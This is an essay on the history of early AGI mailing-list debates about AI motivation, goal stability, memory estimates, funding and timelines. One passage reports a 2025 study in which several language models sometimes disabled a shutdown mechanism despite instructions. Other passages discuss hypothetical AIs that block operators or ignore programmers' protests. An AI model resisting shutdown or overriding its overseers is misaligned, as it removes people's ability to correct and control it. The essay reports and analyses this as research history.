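With an MES, the robot might have an urge to play chess, a reluctance to use force and a tendency to do as people ask. Suppose the urge to play adds 3 points to the option of blocking the operator, and the other two each subtract 2. Blocking scores −1 and standing aside scores 0, so the robot stands aside. Loosemore's version would have far more influences, and the system would settle into a decision without calculating a total.

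He asked Waser what it would mean to put "Improve Thyself" at the top of a goal stack. A program can carry out a specific goal such as "Put the red pyramid on top of the green block", but "Improve Thyself" has so many interpretations that he thought nobody could say what an AI with that goal would do. Nobody had built an AGI with a goal stack, though people assumed the method would extend from moving blocks to pursuing vague goals. In an MES, self-improvement could be a mild tendency, as it is in most people.

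Waser said the goal was indeterminate only because Loosemore had left out any way to evaluate success. He proposed a longer version, in which the system improves itself to get better at achieving an arbitrary set of goals that someone will specify later. He regarded Omohundro's drives as tendencies, rather than absolutes, in any system that examines itself and tries to achieve its goals more effectively. He admitted that this made the claim about self-improvement "basically a definition or a tautology".

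He also denied that the two schemes differed as much as Loosemore thought. For every MES, he claimed, there is a utility function exactly equal to the weighted sum of its urges and constraints. A programmer could give a goal system the weights 3, −2 and −2 and get the same behaviour from the chess robot. His claim holds only if the urges are consistent. An MES that preferred the three cities in a circle would have no equivalent utility function, and people's urges are not obviously more consistent.

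Loosemore offered a counterexample to the supposed drive to protect one's goals. He said he could imagine rewiring one of his own desires as an experiment, even though he did not yet want what he would want afterward. Waser replied that a system with several goals could do the same if its curiosity outweighed a weak attachment to the old desire.

Waser had the stronger argument in this exchange about where the drives come from, since a system can optimise hard without a written goal. But he had to assume that the system optimises, and he agreed that Loosemore's basic MES had no mechanism for doing so. He thought this made the MES safer, because an optimising mechanism could be a single point of failure for Friendliness. He expected people to add one anyway, because they would want a system that could improve itself.

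Loosemore's account of safety changed. In *On the dangers of AI (Phase 2)* (Loosemore, 2005), he imagined an AI that is motivated only by curiosity and discovers that it can choose what to enjoy. He thought it would lean slightly towards compassion, because the alternatives risked wiping out sentient beings, which are rare. Brian Atkins had objected on SL4 that an AI which only wants to make paperclips has no reason to change that. Loosemore answered that he sometimes shouted at his son, regretted it and would gladly switch off his anger, and that he needed no new motive to want this. But his regret presumably came from an existing motive, love for his son.

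By 2011 Loosemore was relying on stability instead. In *Safety of human-like motivation systems* (Loosemore, 2011), he argued that an AGI that starts with empathy for people would keep it, because a very large number of constraints would reinforce one another. He claimed that random damage would be about as likely to make it violent as to give a person a working third arm, and that if it redesigned itself, it would keep its new motives consistent with the original ones. This tendency to preserve its motives is close to the drive he had told Waser an MES need not have.

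He accepted that people are not safe, but attributed their selfishness and aggression to separate modules that designers could leave out. This is hard to reconcile with his complex systems argument, in which an engineer who tidies up the design of a mind may remove something essential. A stable system would also preserve any mistake its designers made in building its empathy.

### Cooperation, upbringing and goal drift

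Waser was more optimistic than Loosemore about optimisers. He called friendliness the "multi-player version of intelligence", meaning that an agent achieves more among other agents by working with them. According to Goertzel and Pitt, he argued in 2008 that friendly AI is essentially inevitable, citing evolution, human history and the economic advantages of cooperation. If two traders each gain 3 a day from their partnership, and one could seize 10 by cheating and ending it, cheating leaves that trader worse off when the partnership would otherwise have lasted at least four more days.

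That calculation holds only if the cheater needs the partner. An AI that could produce the same 3 a day alone would lose nothing by cheating, which is why Yudkowsky's selfish AI cooperates only while it is weak. Hugo de Garis thought a vastly superior mind would be very unlikely to care about benefiting humans, and pointed to how people exploit less intelligent creatures. Waser's argument works best in a world where many AIs and people have similar power.

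Goertzel was less sure than any of them. In *Novamente goal system* (Goertzel, 2002), he proposed making Friendliness dominate his design by constantly activating a goal called MaximizeFriendliness, so that the system would learn to treat its other goals as ways of serving it. He thought this might not last, because if a self-modification made the AI slightly worse at judging what was friendly, it would use that worse judgement to guide the next modification. Forbidding changes to the concept of friendliness would not help much, because its meaning depended on its links to everything else in the system, and those would change. He suggested that regular contact with friendly people might keep the AI's concept close to theirs, just as contact keeps concepts similar among people who share a culture.

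He returned to this problem, "goal drift", in *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems* (Goertzel, 2008). He took his mathematics as a sign that an AI might plausibly keep some important goals people want it to have, but he said he had proved nothing and did not settle how serious the problem was. In the same month he described how a subgoal can persist after the goal it served is gone, as when someone keeps playing a game after losing interest in what it was practice for. He thought AGI designers might want to minimise this, but he also valued play because it lets a mind's goals grow in unpredictable ways.

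Goertzel's policy was to experiment with early systems and learn from them whether a theory of AGI morality was necessary. Yudkowsky answered that without such a theory, Goertzel could not tell whether he needed one, because the early systems might appear to be learning well. This is a serious objection if an AI can quickly go from manageable to uncontrollable. In 2003 Goertzel thought the key division was between people who found such a "hard takeoff" reasonably likely and those who expected a gradual approach. In 2010 he conceded that the Singularity Institute's argument made sense if one accepted its premises, but he did not accept them.

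Mahoney questioned the premise of runaway self-improvement. In *Is there a model for RSI?* (Mahoney, 2008), posted to SL4 in June, he asked whether anyone had a simulation in which agents make themselves more intelligent. He ruled out genetic algorithms in which an outside test picks the winners, and agents that are told how to improve. It was a fair challenge to people who treated the process as obvious. But a real AI could read research papers and run experiments, so it might improve rapidly without meeting his conditions.

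### Loosemore's 2014 paper and the evidence from trained models

Loosemore (2014) renewed his attack on Omohundro in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*. The nanny is an AI instructed to maximise human happiness, which decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip and ignores its programmers' protests. Loosemore argued that an AI would behave this way only if it followed a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", never doubting a conclusion once it had reached one. He thought an intelligent system would know that its concepts are vague, its probabilities may be wrong and its searches sometimes stop too early. It would notice that this knowledge contradicts the doctrine and redesign itself to take more of the context into account. In his view, Omohundro's drives would then be irrelevant, because only an AI that believed itself infallible could pursue a goal so single-mindedly.

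But the nanny can accept that it is fallible, believe the programmers when they say they meant something else, and still have no reason to care. Their protest is evidence about what they wanted, so it changes the nanny's plan only if the nanny's goal depends on what they wanted. Yudkowsky had made this point to Hibbard in 2006, when he wrote that the AI does not receive its code to review, because the AI is the code. Loosemore's argument works better as advice to designers, who could build a system that is uncertain about its instructions and treats a protest as a reason to stop.

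Researchers have since tested large language models, which have no stack of written goals. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) found that several leading models sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task, even when given an instruction not to interfere. How often they disabled it varied with the wording and position of the instruction.

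The shutdown results count against Loosemore's view that such behaviour is peculiar to AIs driven by goal stacks. But the effect of wording seems to fit his account of competing influences better than Omohundro's account of a robot pursuing a single goal. The models may also have learned to finish tasks without reasoning that they would lose something by being shut down. Schlatter and colleagues did not test whether an AI that repeatedly rewrites itself would keep its goals, or whether an MES built around empathy would be as stable as Loosemore said.

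## What was missing, and how soon would it come?

In October 2007 J. Storrs Hall polled the AGI list. He asked members what the biggest technical gap between current AI and AGI was, and whether they had an idea for closing it that the whole field could adopt. He also asked when they expected an AI with a baby's mind and one with a mature, human-equivalent mind, both if the field adopted the idea and if research carried on as it was.

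Mahoney answered on the evening of 18 October, in a message that Porter (2007) copied into his own reply. Mahoney said that, in hindsight, the field had never had enough hardware, but researchers since the 1950s had never known this at the time. He thought they were in the same position in 2007. Working out how much hardware they needed, he said, would only save them from expensive mistakes such as Cyc or the 1959 Russian–English translation project.

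He called the question about a human-equivalent mind meaningless, because intelligence cannot be measured on a single scale. Computers had passed people on some scales in the 1940s, and he thought the goal of AGI was to do people's work, not to build human minds. He also thought a plan would not affect the timing, because the value of all human labour, $66 trillion a year, was already enough incentive, and nobody on the list had "the One Big Breakthrough".

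Much of this has held up. Researchers already had the basic method for training neural networks in the 1980s. It became far more powerful with faster machines and more data, though researchers also needed new designs such as the transformer. Mahoney was also right about the single scale. By late 2026 AI systems had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, but they still gave wrong answers to some visual questions that most people find easy.

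Goertzel took nearly the opposite view in the interview with Nason, which came out two days after Mahoney's message. He said that hardware would not be the limit, and that success depended on having the right design and teaching it for long enough. He believed that his team had the right design.

### How much does a person know?

Mahoney was uncertain about hardware because two ways of estimating memory gave very different results. Cognitive models suggested that a person remembers about 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes. But the brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If each synapse stores one bit, an AGI might need a million times more memory than the cognitive models imply.

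He gave three sources for the lower number. Turing had proposed it in 1950 without explaining it. Thomas Landauer, a psychologist, had reached it by testing how much people recall. Finally, people hear and read about a billion characters of language by adulthood, or about 10⁹ bits at Shannon's estimate of one bit per character.

Memory for pictures leads to a similar answer. In a 1973 experiment, people looked at 10,000 pictures, one every 5.6 seconds, and Mahoney recalled that they scored about 79% when tested. He estimated that a program could do as well by storing 16 bits per picture, or about 2.8 bits a second. At that rate, someone awake for 16 hours a day would take about 17 years to collect 10⁹ bits.

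Mahoney saw two problems with this. People remember a picture of a dog smoking a pipe better than a picture of an ordinary dog, so vivid pictures may take up more memory. Recall tests also cannot measure learned skills such as catching a ball. But he doubted that such skills could account for the gap, since bears and deer have smaller brains and run over rough ground about as well as people do.

Porter thought 10⁹ bits was far too small, and estimated human knowledge of the world at 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ bits. He assumed each node or link in a network of knowledge would take about 1,000 bits, so 10⁹ bits could hold only a million of them. He recalled that one model of part of the visual system already used several million. He blamed the low figure on a "small hardware mindset" that researchers had acquired from working on small machines.

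Porter also made an estimate based on the brain. He multiplied the cortex's 3 × 10¹² active synapses by ten bytes each, to record a synapse's strength and its place in the network, and got about 3 × 10¹⁴ bits. He argued that the brain consumes so much energy that evolution would not have kept all this capacity unless it was useful.

That might show that the synapses do something useful, but not that each stores a separate piece of knowledge. In *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, Merkle makes this objection to synapse counts in general. He prefers Landauer's approach of measuring what people remember, because the brain is highly redundant.

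Vladimir Nesov, another list member, suggested how both numbers could be right. A neuron can learn that two events go together only if it happens to receive signals from both at the right times. Nobody can say in advance which combinations will matter, so a brain needs a huge number of connections to detect them, and most of these may never store anything. He roughly calculated that a brain that needs all 10¹⁵ synapses in order to learn might use only about 10¹⁰ to hold what it knows. Mahoney replied that simpler models, which ignore the exact timing of signals, had worked well on small AI tasks. In one of these models, a network could store 0.15 bits per synapse, but this accounts for less than one of the six orders of magnitude between the original two numbers.

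By 21 October Loosemore had renamed the thread "Bogus Neuroscience", and Porter told him that he seemed more interested in the flaws in other people's work than in its merits.

Language models now provide a comparison for Porter's range that nobody on the list had. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released for anyone to download in 2025, has a trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. At 16 bits each, they take up 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, just inside that range.

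But this is the size of the file, and the model may store much less than the file could hold. In *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, John Morris and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random strings, which contain no pattern and so can be reproduced only by memorising them. The models could memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter. If the same rate holds for a trillion parameters, the total is 3.6 × 10¹² bits, about a third of Porter's lowest figure and 3,600 times Mahoney's.

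A model with about 280 million parameters could hold 10⁹ bits. In 2019, OpenAI released a version of GPT-2 slightly larger than that. It wrote fluent sentences but soon drifted off topic. Small models have improved since, but none of that size comes close to an adult's general knowledge, so Mahoney's number was probably too low as a guide to what engineers would have to build.

Mahoney's estimate could still be closer than Porter's to what one person knows, because a large model has learned facts in more subjects and languages than any person. A later essay, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, puts the brain's learned information at no more than about 10¹¹ bits. If the true figure is near that limit, Mahoney's estimate was too low by a factor of 100, and even Porter's lowest was too high by the same factor.

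Porter also expected that in seven years, by 2014, a manufacturer could build a machine with 10¹³ bytes of memory, a third of it fast, for about $40,000 and sell it for several hundred thousand. He was about right on the price but some eight years early. Nvidia's DGX H100, an AI server announced in 2022, has roughly as much fast memory as he described and more than enough storage, and it sold for a few hundred thousand dollars.

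### Hanson's question

In November 2007 Robin Hanson was preparing an article for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* on the Singularity, by which he meant rapid and large social change caused by AI at or above the human level. After ten years as an AI researcher, he thought progress towards explicitly coded AI was very slow. He guessed that whole brain emulation, in which a computer simulates the cells and connections of a particular brain, would succeed first if it became feasible within the next century. He asked the AGI list and SL4 for the best case for rapid progress without emulation, using arguments that should convince a wide academic audience.

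Yudkowsky disputed the assumption that brain emulation would come first. He asked whether anyone had ever *first* duplicated a useful biological effect by copying its low-level parts without understanding how they produced it. One example would not have surprised him, but three would have. People built cars without copying the biochemistry of horses. In 1890 it was easier to imagine a flying machine that looked and flapped like a bird than one that worked in some other way, but the other kind came first. He thought people expected emulation to come first only because they could picture copying a brain but not understanding one.

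He limited his argument to the order of events. Someone in 1880 could reasonably have guessed that aircraft unlike birds would come before mechanical birds, but could not have known when. The argument therefore gave Hanson no reason to expect AI soon.

In *What best evidence for fast AI?*, Hanson (2007) admitted that he knew of no important case of people copying a biological system without understanding it. But he argued that people often copy other things they don't understand when they care only about inputs and outputs. They record music, move old software to new computers, and reverse-engineer devices by copying complex designs. He thought a brain was more like software than like a wing, and that nobody had previously wanted to reproduce the behaviour of complex biological software. This is a good reply, because Yudkowsky's cars and bridges are cases where people wanted a physical effect.

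Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky described what happened. Engineers have not emulated a human brain. In 2024 researchers completed a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons, while a human brain has about 86 billion. Yudkowsky was therefore right about the order. But he also expected that intelligence would have "ceased to be mysterious" by the time people duplicated it, and the developers of language models cannot explain most of what goes on inside them. They trained networks to predict human writing, which copies what people produce without copying their brains. This method is more like Hanson's recorded music than his emulations, and it is less like an aeroplane whose designers understood lift than it is like either of those.

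Emulation still had supporters among people who went to AGI conferences. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* reports a later survey in which Nick Bostrom and Vincent Müller asked which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. Respondents could choose several. In the AGI conference group, 46% chose emulation, but nobody did in a group drawn from the 100 most-cited AI authors.

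Loosemore gave Hanson a different answer. He thought conventional AI would not produce an AGI for a long time, if ever. He also thought people working on emulation were wildly optimistic, partly because they had no tools for observing a living brain in enough detail. But he said progress under his own method, theoretical psychology, need not resemble that of the previous fifty years, and he felt that human-level AGI "might happen in the coming decade". He mentioned some early successes, but the first was a paper in press on what brain imaging can tell psychologists, which is weak support for a timetable for building software.

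The decade ended in 2017 without a human-level AGI. This is little evidence against Loosemore's method, because the field never adopted it. There is stronger evidence against his pessimism about everyone else. Neural networks had been a standard part of AI since the 1980s, and conventional researchers produced the systems of 2026 by scaling them up, using very little cognitive psychology.

### Who would pay for it?

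Loosemore also needed money, and in the same month he argued about venture capital with J. Andrew Rogers, another list member. Loosemore said investors had sometimes backed projects before anyone knew whether they were feasible, and that he had seen this as an insider. He and Goertzel believed no prototype could show in advance whether an AGI project would work. Loosemore concluded that if venture capitalists wanted AGI, they would have to fund the last stage of research without that assurance.

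Rogers thought this would scare off venture capitalists, who manage other people's money and can be sued if they check an investment carelessly. He recommended wealthy individuals instead, because they invest their own money and can accept terrible odds. He dismissed the claim about prototypes as little more than intuition, because anyone who understood the problem well enough to prove the claim could probably build the AGI. He also suggested that Loosemore solve an easier problem in computer science, sell the result and pay for the research himself.

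Investors later took the kind of risk Loosemore had in mind. Shane Legg's company DeepMind raised private money to pursue AGI when it had no product. The largest sums came after 2020, though, once developers could show that language models improved predictably with more computing power and data. Small models proved useful as prototypes for large ones, which Loosemore had thought impossible.

Others looked for a way to do without investors. In December 2007 list members discussed an "AGI-at-home" network of volunteers' personal computers. Porter liked the idea for experiments with language, but thought the hard part of AGI would need far more bandwidth between processors than home connections could provide. Companies now train their largest models in data centres with very fast links between chips, much as he would have expected.

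### The forecasts and their outcomes

Goertzel gave the earliest dates. He told Nason that a Singularity by 2015 was "not an absurdity" and that one by 2020 should be achievable with a concerted effort. A 2008 summary of his plan to raise AIs in virtual worlds, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank, was titled *Nine Years to a Positive Singularity*, which implies a date of about 2017. In an undated blog comment, he thought it reasonably likely that OpenCogPrime, the successor to Novamente, could reach human level in three to ten years with enough funding, which he put at $10 million a year for a decade, or perhaps as little as $1.5 million a year.

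All these dates have passed. Goertzel could fairly answer that they were conditional on money and effort, and his projects were short of both. He also said in the comment that being wrong by a factor of five would not change his mind about the work, but a factor of ten would make him hesitate. The more serious problem for his forecast is that the field's most capable systems came from a method he had considered and rejected.

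In *Is Google Secretly Creating an AGI?*, Goertzel recalls a talk he gave at Google in 2007. Peter Norvig, the company's director of research, introduced him and joked that he had entered "human-level intelligence" in Google's planning software for 2030, and that within an hour someone had scheduled a Macintosh version for 90 days later. Goertzel wondered whether 23 years was just long enough to make it somebody else's problem. He thought AGI was a deep conceptual problem about the nature of cognition, which Google's culture of excellent coding and masses of data would not solve. He predicted that the company would buy an AGI before it built one.

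Google did buy DeepMind in 2014. But Google's own researchers published the transformer in 2017, and the models that followed depended heavily on great coding and lots of data. Norvig's half-serious date of 2030 looks much better than Goertzel's serious ones, although it has not arrived and Norvig never said what would count.

Most people interested in the subject expected a longer wait. Bruce Klein, AGIRI's director, asked online in 2007 when AI would surpass human-level intelligence. According to AI Impacts' *Klein AGI Survey*, he got 888 replies, about half of them with dates before 2050.

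At the AGI-09 conference, Seth Baum and colleagues, including Goertzel, questioned 21 attendees in more detail, 17 of whom were actively doing AI research. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* gives their median estimates of when an AI would pass a Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as a person in written conversation: a 10% chance by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. AI Impacts points out that people who attend an AGI conference are probably more optimistic than most researchers.

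In this case they were not optimistic enough, at least about a short test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025) had judges talk to a person and a program for five minutes, then decide which was the person. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to adopt a human persona, the judges picked it 73% of the time. When attendees had asked Baum's group about the test, the group encouraged them to think of an hour-long one, because a chatbot might get through five minutes with tricks. The 2025 result therefore does not fully settle the forecast, but it came 15 years before the median date they gave for a 50% chance of passing.

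The attendees' predictions about funding were less accurate. When asked to imagine an extra $100 billion (a typing error made it $1 billion on some forms), they moved their dates by only a few years. Many thought that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated people, and some feared that a huge programme would back one approach and crowd out the rest, as Japan's Fifth Generation project had in the 1980s. A strong majority also expected designs that combined several methods to matter more than narrow technical approaches. Companies later spent far more than $100 billion, most of it on one family of methods, and progress sped up, so Mahoney's guess about hardware was a better guide than the attendees' theories.
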